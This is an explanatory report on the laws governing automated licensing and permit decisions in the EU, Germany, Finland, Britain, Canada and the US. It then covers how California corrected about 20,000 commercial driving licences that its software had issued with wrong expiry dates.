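Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows full automation of a decision only if another legal provision permits it for that kind of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion if it may choose between outcomes, and a margin of assessment if courts largely accept its judgement on a legal term. German states and municipalities issue most licences, so the states' own acts matter too. North Rhine-Westphalia's act has the same wording, according to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz NRW*. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, write that automation lets civil servants concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need human judgement.

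Under this rule, a German city couldn't let software alone decide on a survey waiver like the one Seattle's staff granted for the basement, because a waiver is discretionary. The owner of a German security firm must be "reliable", which is a vague term, but courts review it in full, so in law the authority has no margin of assessment. Section 35a therefore wouldn't stop legislators from letting software judge reliability, although this takes as much judgement as deciding whether a café owner is "suitable".

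Section 24 of the Act also requires an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated procedure would not pick up, according to the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the federal justice ministry). The authority would have to take the weddings into account if the café owner described them in a covering letter, but section 24 makes no difference if the owner never mentions them.

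Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, set a slightly different limit. According to *Automated decision-making*, an account of the law by the pension insurer Varma, an authority may automate a decision if it needs no case-specific consideration, or if a person has already assessed the parts that do. Once a food inspector has recorded that a kitchen is suitable, software could therefore check the fee and issue the licence.

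Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher, notes that the Finnish bill covered only rule-based automation. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, uses no learning AI in its automated decisions, and its officials decide any case that needs individual assessment. A Finnish authority must make a separate decision to use automation for each kind of case. The decision states the grounds and the applicable laws, according to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*.

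Sweden is more permissive. Since 2018 its general law on public administration has listed an automated procedure as one way to make a decision.

### When an officer signs the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Licensing authorities will mostly need the last exception, and Finnish Customs describes Finland's 2023 rules as providing that legal basis. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company that applies for a licence can't rely on it.

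Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an agency may be able to avoid it easily by having an officer sign whatever the software proposes. Finland's law on automated decisions doesn't apply to such cases. For example, a system at the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) can draft a decision for an officer without this being automated decision-making under the law.

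In December 2023 a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made leaving the final decision to someone else a less reliable way to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

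In Canada, software approves eligibility for work permit extensions and an officer checks only admissibility. If an EU immigration office did the same, the software's finding could be an automated decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, regardless of who signs the permit. This reading is likely but not certain, because the SCHUFA case began with a refusal. The wording of Article 22 also covers favourable decisions, but a successful applicant has no reason to invoke it.

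Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows automated decisions with significant effects, as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so automatically renewing a bus driver's licence from a medical form needs a firmer legal basis than renewing a café's licence.

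The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An officer who clicks "grant" without opening the file would presumably not meet that standard.

### Canada's impact assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. It applies to fixed-rule systems as well as AI. Having an officer sign the decision doesn't remove the duty, because the Directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Directive doesn't bind provinces or cities, so it doesn't cover Toronto's pre-check for building permits.

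The assessment is an online questionnaire. Its weighted questions cover the system's design, algorithm and data, the type of decision and its likely impact, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level, which determines what the department must do.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice | Who may make the final decision |
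|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (little impact) | Up to 25% | None | None | Software |
| 2 (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one qualified reviewer | Plain-language notice | Software |
| 3 (high) | 51–75% | At least one qualified reviewer | Notice and a published description of the system | A person |
| 4 (very high) | 76–100% | At least two qualified reviewers | Notice and a published description of the system | A person |

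According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department must publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live.

The line between levels 2 and 3 matters most because a person must make the final decision only at level 3 or above. Good safeguards can move a project from level 3 to level 2. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the project's impact score. A score of 55% would then drop to about 47%, and software could make the final decision. The measures that a level requires can't lower it in this way, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and only a new assessment can change the level.

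IRCC rated its tool for work permit extensions as moderate (level 2). The Directive therefore required a peer review and a notice to applicants, but it allowed software to make the final decision. IRCC has an officer make that decision instead.

The Directive defines the levels by the effects on individuals and communities, including their health and economic interests, and how easily those effects can be reversed. A department could therefore count the harm a wrong approval does to other people. But its answers to the questionnaire depend on which effects it thinks of, and IRCC's assessment of its study permit tool judged reversibility by what a refused student could do.

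### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" AI systems and few on most others. Before a provider (usually the developer) puts a high-risk system on the market, it must manage the system's risks, check its training data, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its purpose, or if it is a safety component of certain products.

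The list includes AI that helps to examine applications for visas, residence permits and asylum, and AI that assesses people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, such as unemployment benefit or social housing. It doesn't include AI that helps to process applications for licences to sell food, drive a bus or build a house. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms this indirectly. In a passage on AI outside the high-risk class, it gives the example of biased tools that score applications for "public permits or licences".

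The amendment also lets authorities use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to check such tools for bias if they have no other way to do so, but it doesn't require them to check.

The Act doesn't apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover COMPASS, New York's licensing system.

### Completeness checks and flags under the exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if its role is limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work that a person has finished, detecting patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The provider decides whether an exemption applies, but must document its reasons and register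 the system in an EU database.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these tests to many examples, including the following tools for visa applications.

| AI tool | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that required fields and documents are present | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Transcribes interviews | Exempt | Preparatory task |
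| Looks for patterns in completed decisions, for quality control | Exempt | Doesn't propose outcomes in live cases |
| Looks for signs of forgery in documents | High-risk | Assesses evidence |
| Flags applicants who seem likely to overstay | High-risk | Profiles a person |

Under the draft, a completeness check is exempt unless it also assesses the content of an application or determines its "procedural track". A program that checked for missing documents and also sent the simpler-looking files to junior officers would probably lose the exemption.

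An AI tool that flags anomalies among visa applicants counts as high-risk even if an officer then examines and decides each case. In its draft, the European Commission takes the same view of tools that flag benefit claims, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal. The draft discusses the effect on people who are flagged, but not the improper claims that are approved because the tool failed to flag them.

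An authority can't avoid the duties by splitting a system into parts. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system calculates overstay rates for groups of travellers, and an ordinary rules engine applies them to named individuals. The combination is high-risk even though neither part is on its own. An EU consulate would probably also have a high-risk system if it copied Canada's method for visitor visas, in which machine learning generates if-then rules that ordinary software applies.

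The exemption for detecting patterns may be too narrow to cover audits of automatic approvals. It applies to AI that detects oddities in decisions after a person has completed the assessment. If software approved a visa and no person assessed the application, this condition isn't met. An AI system that flags doubtful approvals of this kind might therefore be high-risk itself, even though it would be used to find errors that nobody reports.

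These examples could still change. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and appears not to have issued a final version. The guidelines won't be binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

The high-risk duties for systems on the list start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Systems that public authorities already use by the starting date generally have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. A visa office that introduced a risk score in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

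### Federal rules in the United States

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them afterwards, train the staff who use them and give affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum would apply if the immigration service used AI to decide who gets a green card. It doesn't apply to state driving licences or city building permits, which make up most of the American cases described above.

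### Reasons, appeals and corrections

Refused applicants have several rights. Suppose a register wrongly lists a conviction against the café owner, and the council refuses the renewal because of it. If the council has to give reasons, the owner learns about the false entry and can get the register corrected and ask for a new decision.

The laws described above support each of these steps. The GDPR lets people see and correct the data an authority holds about them. Canada's Directive requires an explanation when a system at level 2 or above contributes to denying someone a service, and requires departments to give people a way to challenge automated decisions, according to the law firm Osler. Article 86 of the AI Act will let people ask how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that harmed them. The full text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus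 on AI* (2026).

Finnish authorities offer an administrative review of automated negative decisions, according to the Legal Register Centre. Finnish Customs has begun to automate some of these reviews, so a person doesn't necessarily carry them out.

All of these rights depend on someone being unhappy with the result. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki studied comments submitted by organisations and others while Finland was drafting its administrative legislation. They found that automation makes individuals the quality controllers of public administration, according to India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*. That may work for wrong refusals, if people have the time and knowledge to complain, but not for errors that nobody notices.

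The duty to give reasons has a similar limit. Under section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority need not give reasons for granting an application if the decision doesn't affect anyone else's rights. This avoids letters that nobody would read, but an auditor who later opens the file may find no explanation of why the authority approved the application.

### People harmed by someone else's licence

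A wrong approval can put third parties at risk, such as wedding guests or bus passengers, who might have no right to challenge it even if they found out about it.

Neighbours of a building site are an exception. In Germany, they can challenge a building permit if it breaks a rule meant to protect them, such as the minimum distance between buildings. This works because neighbours can see the construction and know whom to complain to.

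The AI Act gives third parties little more. Only the person subject to a decision has the right to an explanation, so a passenger can't use it to ask about a driver's licence. Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the authority that enforces it. But a passenger would first have to know that an AI system was involved, and driving licences aren't on the Act's high-risk list.

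The European Commission considers wrong approvals in one place in its draft. It treats a tool that grants public benefits as high-risk even when the grant is a mistake, because the authority may later take the money back, which would hurt the recipient.

### Duties to check approvals

An authority's duty to check its own decisions applies even when nobody complains. Canada's Directive requires departments to monitor their systems' outcomes on a schedule and verify that those outcomes comply with the law. Finland's rules require monitoring of automated decisions. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting data on the systems' performance, and the American memorandum also requires ongoing monitoring.

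These duties are broad enough to include wrong approvals, but they don't require the authority to review any approved applications. A department could monitor a system by tracking complaints, crashes and differences between groups of applicants without ever opening an approved file. The agencies that Sweden's auditors examined had much the same gap.

The AI Act's duties are also poorly targeted for preventing dangerous wrong approvals. They will cover visas, where a wrong approval seldom endangers anyone physically, but not food businesses, house plans or bus drivers, where a wrong approval can injure people.

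More specific duties exist outside licensing, such as the American rule on reviewing disability approvals. A German tax rule is closer to the problem of automatic approval. Under section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, tax offices may use software to decide which returns need an official's attention. If they do, they must randomly select enough cases for officials to examine in full, let officials choose any other case to examine, and regularly review whether the system is achieving its aims.

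The Code doesn't define "enough", so a tax office could still draw a sample too small to find rare errors. But unlike the general laws on automated decisions described above, it requires a random sample as a condition of using the software. A licensing law could adopt the same condition with few changes.

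## Correcting licences issued in error

When an authority finds wrong licences, it has to fix more than its software, because the people who hold them may depend on them for a living. In September 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gave California a list of steps for correcting its commercial driving licences, many of which outlasted the holder's authorised stay because of a software fault. The list didn't tell the state to sort the holders by what was wrong, hear from them, test the repair on old cases or tell the public. With those additions, the procedure is:

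1. Pause the automatic approvals that the fault could affect, and send those applications to staff.
2. Search every record for the fault.
3. Separate holders who were never entitled to a licence from those whose licence only has a wrong date.
4. Notify each holder of the fault, the evidence and how to respond.
5. Correct the licence or revoke it.
6. Repair the rule.
7. Run old cases through the repaired software as a test.
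8. Publish what happened.

### Pausing and searching

FMCSA told California on 26 September to stop issuing these licences immediately. The state says it did, but its software kept removing a restriction that had limited some drivers to work within California until they turned 21. On 15 October it removed the restriction for one driver. Six days later that driver hit a queue of stopped vehicles on a California freeway, and three people died.

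FMCSA argues that a proper pause might have prevented the crash. The state replies that lifting the restriction didn't count as issuing a licence. The link is uncertain because the crash happened in California, where the driver could already do some commercial driving. Even so, a pause should cover every change the software makes to the affected licences, including those nobody applies for. The state switched off the automatic lifting of this restriction on 30 October.

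A pause also needs a condition for ending it. California still wasn't issuing these licences in July 2026, according to Trucking Dive, a trade news site. Even holders whose licences had the right date couldn't renew them or replace a lost card.

Finding the wrongly issued licences was much quicker. By 26 October, a month after FMCSA's letter, California had compared the dates in more than 65,000 records and found about 20,000 licences valid beyond the holder's authorised stay, according to Overdrive's *California refuses to revoke 20,000 wrongly issued CDLs in note to DOT* (2025).

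This was about 31% of the records, compared with 25% for all faults combined in FMCSA's sample. The sample was small, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Sorting the holders

A search for wrong dates finds people in very different positions, who need different remedies.

| Holder's position | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| Still entitled, but the licence has the wrong date | Replace it with a corrected one |
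| Has since become a citizen or permanent resident | Confirm the new status and issue an ordinary licence |
| Entitled at the time, but the papers have since expired | Ask for new papers, and revoke if there are none |
| Never entitled | Revoke, after giving the holder a chance to respond |
| The authority can't tell | Let the holder qualify again |

About 2,000 of California's drivers had become citizens or permanent residents by January 2026. The state also identified about 1,600 licences held by Mexican and Canadian citizens whom FMCSA considers ineligible for this type of licence. The state had earlier argued that eligibility depends on where drivers have their permanent home, not on their citizenship.

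In a separate case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles used the last remedy in the table. In July 2026 it gave 11,000 drivers 30 days to retake the written test or lose their licences (Chakraborty, 2026, *California DMV gives 11,000 drivers 30 days to retake written test*). The department said it had found irregularities but didn't explain them. Retesting lets drivers who know the rules keep their licences, though they may reasonably want to know why they have to take the test again.

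### California's dispute over revocation

California at first refused to revoke the 20,000 licences with wrong dates, arguing that they broke state law but no federal rule. Less than two weeks later it reversed its decision, and on 6 November it told about 17,400 drivers that it would cancel their licences in 60 days. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the reversal to the threat to withhold highway money, according to Overdrive.

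The state told FMCSA that drivers could avoid cancellation by presenting papers that lasted at least as long as their licence. But KQED's *Advocates Worry California Immigrant Truckers Still Face Uncertainty After License Debacle* reports that the letters offered no way to submit new papers. Even as the state described it, the test would fail a driver with a licence valid until 2030 and a new work card valid until 2027, when the obvious correction was to shorten the licence to 2027.

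The state planned to start issuing corrected licences on 17 December, but FMCSA forbade this the day before. On 30 December the state postponed the cancellations to 6 March 2026 to allow more time for talks. FMCSA had not agreed to the delay, and on 7 January it announced that it would withhold about $158 million in highway funds for the fiscal year starting that October.

Meanwhile, drivers had sued the state. In early March an Alameda County judge ruled that the department had broken state law by giving them no chance to contest the decision, apply again or get a hearing, according to KQED. The judge ordered the department to accept new applications and issue licences to eligible drivers within a reasonable time.

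The department could accept the applications but not grant them, because a federal appeals court refused that same week to suspend FMCSA's ban on reissuing licences. On 6 March the department cancelled about 13,000 licences. The department says it will keep new applications open for up to a year (California DMV, 2026).

Ten days later, the new federal rule limited these licences to two kinds of temporary worker and one kind of investor. FMCSA requires reissued licences to meet the rules in force on the day of reissue. An asylum seeker who qualified in 2023, and whose licence was wrong only in its date, will therefore probably not get it back even if FMCSA lifts its ban. In May the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the rule while it considers whether the rule is lawful.

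On 11 September, the same court heard California's challenge to the funding penalty. The judges asked whether the Transportation Department had any authority to withhold the money, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes DOT Authority To Withhold Calif. Funds*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

California might have avoided part of this conflict by negotiating a longer schedule at the start. FMCSA told New York that a correction schedule could allow time for any procedure state law requires. California agreed to a 60-day deadline that did not provide for the hearings its own law required.

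### Why the counts differ

Reports on California give at least five different numbers of faulty licences, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 65,000 | Records the state searched |
| 20,100 | Licences that outlasted the holder's authorised stay when the state issued them |
| 17,400 | Drivers notified on 6 November 2025 (some reports give 17,000 or 17,300) |
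| 2,700 | Remaining drivers with wrong dates, whom the state notified later |
| 1,600 | Licences held by Mexican and Canadian citizens whom FMCSA considers ineligible |
| 13,000 | Licences the state cancelled on 6 March 2026 |

The two groups of notified drivers total 20,100, and the 1,600 may overlap with them. Duffy said in December that 17,000 licences "were pulled", but by then the drivers had only received notices.

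The state cancelled about 7,100 fewer licences than it had found with wrong dates. The 2,000 new citizens and permanent residents probably account for some of the difference. The department hasn't explained the other 5,000 or so. Some of those licences may have expired in the meantime, and some drivers may have given theirs up.

### New York's refusal and the REAL ID replacements

New York refused to revoke any licences or identify the affected drivers. FMCSA said it would withhold $73.5 million, and up to $147 million in later years if the state kept refusing. Rahman reported that a federal appeals court overturned the penalty in November 2026 because the old rules didn't require the dates to match.

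New York refused to cooperate and has won in court, while California cooperated for a time and still faces the larger penalty. The New York ruling may help California, which makes the same argument about the old rules, but it doesn't bind the court hearing California's case. The ruling also wouldn't make California's licences correct, because state law required them to expire when the holder's authorised stay ended.

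New York could have searched its records without revoking any licences. It would then know which drivers to ask for new papers, whatever the courts decided about the dates. Some of its drivers may have lost their right to stay in the country years before their licences expire.

California handled its REAL ID error much more gently, although the error affected 16 times as many people. The California DMV promised the 325,000 holders faster processing and waived the fees. Eligible holders can get a new REAL ID, and others may be able to get an ordinary licence.

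The commercial drivers had to pay a non-refundable fee to reapply. Cancellation also took away their permission to drive a car. Those who didn't reapply for a commercial licence needed a new ordinary one, which meant another visit, a vision test, a photograph and a fee.

In both cases the state's software had set the wrong date. The main difference was that no federal order stopped the department from replacing the REAL IDs. That difference doesn't explain the fees. The Asian Law Caucus's *Civil Rights Organizations, Affected Communities Applaud Ruling in Favor of Immigrant Truckers’ Rights* quotes a Sikh community group that wanted the state to correct the licences automatically and without charge. This seems fair, because the drivers did not cause the error.

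### Public safety and the holder's living

The case for quick revocation is strongest when the error bears on whether the holder can do the work safely. If a bus driver got a licence despite a dangerous heart condition, the authority should immediately stop the driver from working and hold the hearing afterwards. Even if the driver did nothing wrong, waiting for the hearing would endanger equally blameless passengers who can't protect themselves.

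FMCSA calls California's licences a significant safety risk. It argues that drivers shouldn't keep a commercial licence after losing the right to live or work in the country. It also says that states didn't check foreign applicants' driving records abroad as thoroughly as American applicants' records at home, so an applicant could have caused a fatal crash abroad without the state knowing. Correcting the licences also matters legally, because a limit on how long a licence lasts means little if the state ignores it whenever its software makes a mistake.

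The drivers, who include truckers, bus drivers and city workers, had passed the knowledge and driving tests, and the state says all of them had permission to work when it issued their licences. A wrong expiry date is not evidence of how well someone drives, and a gap in checks on foreign driving records would affect licences with correct dates just as much.

The evidence that these drivers are more dangerous is also weak. When the D.C. Circuit suspended an earlier version of the federal rule in *Jorge Lujan v. FMCSA* (2025), it noted that FMCSA had conceded that it lacked sufficient evidence linking a driver's country of domicile to safety. The court also faulted the agency for not considering the harm to licence holders, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA's non-domiciled CDL rule in limbo after court grants emergency stay motion*.

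For most of the 20,100 drivers, a corrected licence would have expired with their papers, as FMCSA wanted, and let them work until then. Enforcing the rules conflicted with protecting a driver's job only when the driver had no right to a licence or had papers that had already expired.

### How the law weighs a holder's reliance

American constitutional law mainly controls how an authority takes a licence away. In Bell v. Burson (1971) the US Supreme Court held that a state can't suspend a driving licence without a fair procedure, partly because the holder may need it to earn a living. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) it held that courts should decide what procedure is fair by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards.

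California's drivers could lose their jobs, and the risk of a mistake was considerable because a search that compares old dates can't identify drivers who have since renewed their work cards. Letting drivers send in their new cards would have put little burden on the state. But a driver who was never eligible for a licence can still lose it after a fair hearing.

In Germany, section 48 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority withdraw an unlawful approval, but the licence holder can claim compensation for losses from relying on the approval if that reliance deserves protection. For example, a driver might have bought a truck because the licence was supposed to last five years. Germany has separate rules for driving licences, but the general rule is useful for comparison.

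Holders can't claim this protection if they knew the approval was unlawful or got it by giving information that was wrong or incomplete in an important respect. California's drivers had shown the state valid papers, so their reliance would probably deserve protection. The café owner's reliance probably wouldn't, because the form was incomplete, even though the owner left the weddings off in good faith.

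A German authority normally has one year to withdraw an approval after it learns of the facts that justify doing so. If it finds a fault but takes longer than that to act, it may have to leave the affected licences in force.

### Repairing the rule and testing it

For California's fault, the repaired rule could be short:

expiry date = the earlier of the standard expiry date and the end of the authorised stay

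The state can test the repair by running the 65,000 old records through the new software without changing any licences. The software should shorten about 20,100 and leave the other 44,900 as they are. If it shortens 30,000, either the search missed some wrong licences or the repair is faulty. For instance, the software might treat a blank end date as one that has already passed, which would hurt people whose stay has no fixed end.

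If the software uses a learned model, staff should also check cases unrelated to the original fault, because retraining a model to read work cards better may make it worse at reading medical forms. They need to apply the law in force on the day of each old decision, or the test will count every change in the law as an error.

The authority should then publish how many people were affected, what caused the error, when it occurred, how it was fixed and what happened to the licence holders. California's REAL ID statement covers most of this. In the commercial licence case, FMCSA asked for a list of every driver with a faulty licence, and the state offered only a sample. The state may have had good reason to protect the drivers' privacy, but it could still publish totals showing what happened to the 5,000 or so licences missing from its count of cancellations.

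### What early detection would have saved

California's month-long search would have worked just as well in earlier years. If about 31% of the dates were already wrong, a random sample of ten records would have had a 98% chance of including at least one wrong date.

Before September 2025, the state could have replaced the licences with wrong dates under rules that still accepted any valid work card, with no federal deadline and no order against reissuing licences. Replacing all 20,100 would surely have cost much less than $158 million, which is about $7,900 per licence.

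Early correction would have helped the drivers more than the state. With the right date on their licences, they could have kept working until their papers expired, and those whose papers expired before the rules changed could have renewed. The new federal rule stopped most of them from renewing after March 2026, but the California DMV let drivers whose licences had the right date keep them until they expired. A driver with a corrected licence and a work card valid until 2028 could still be driving a truck.
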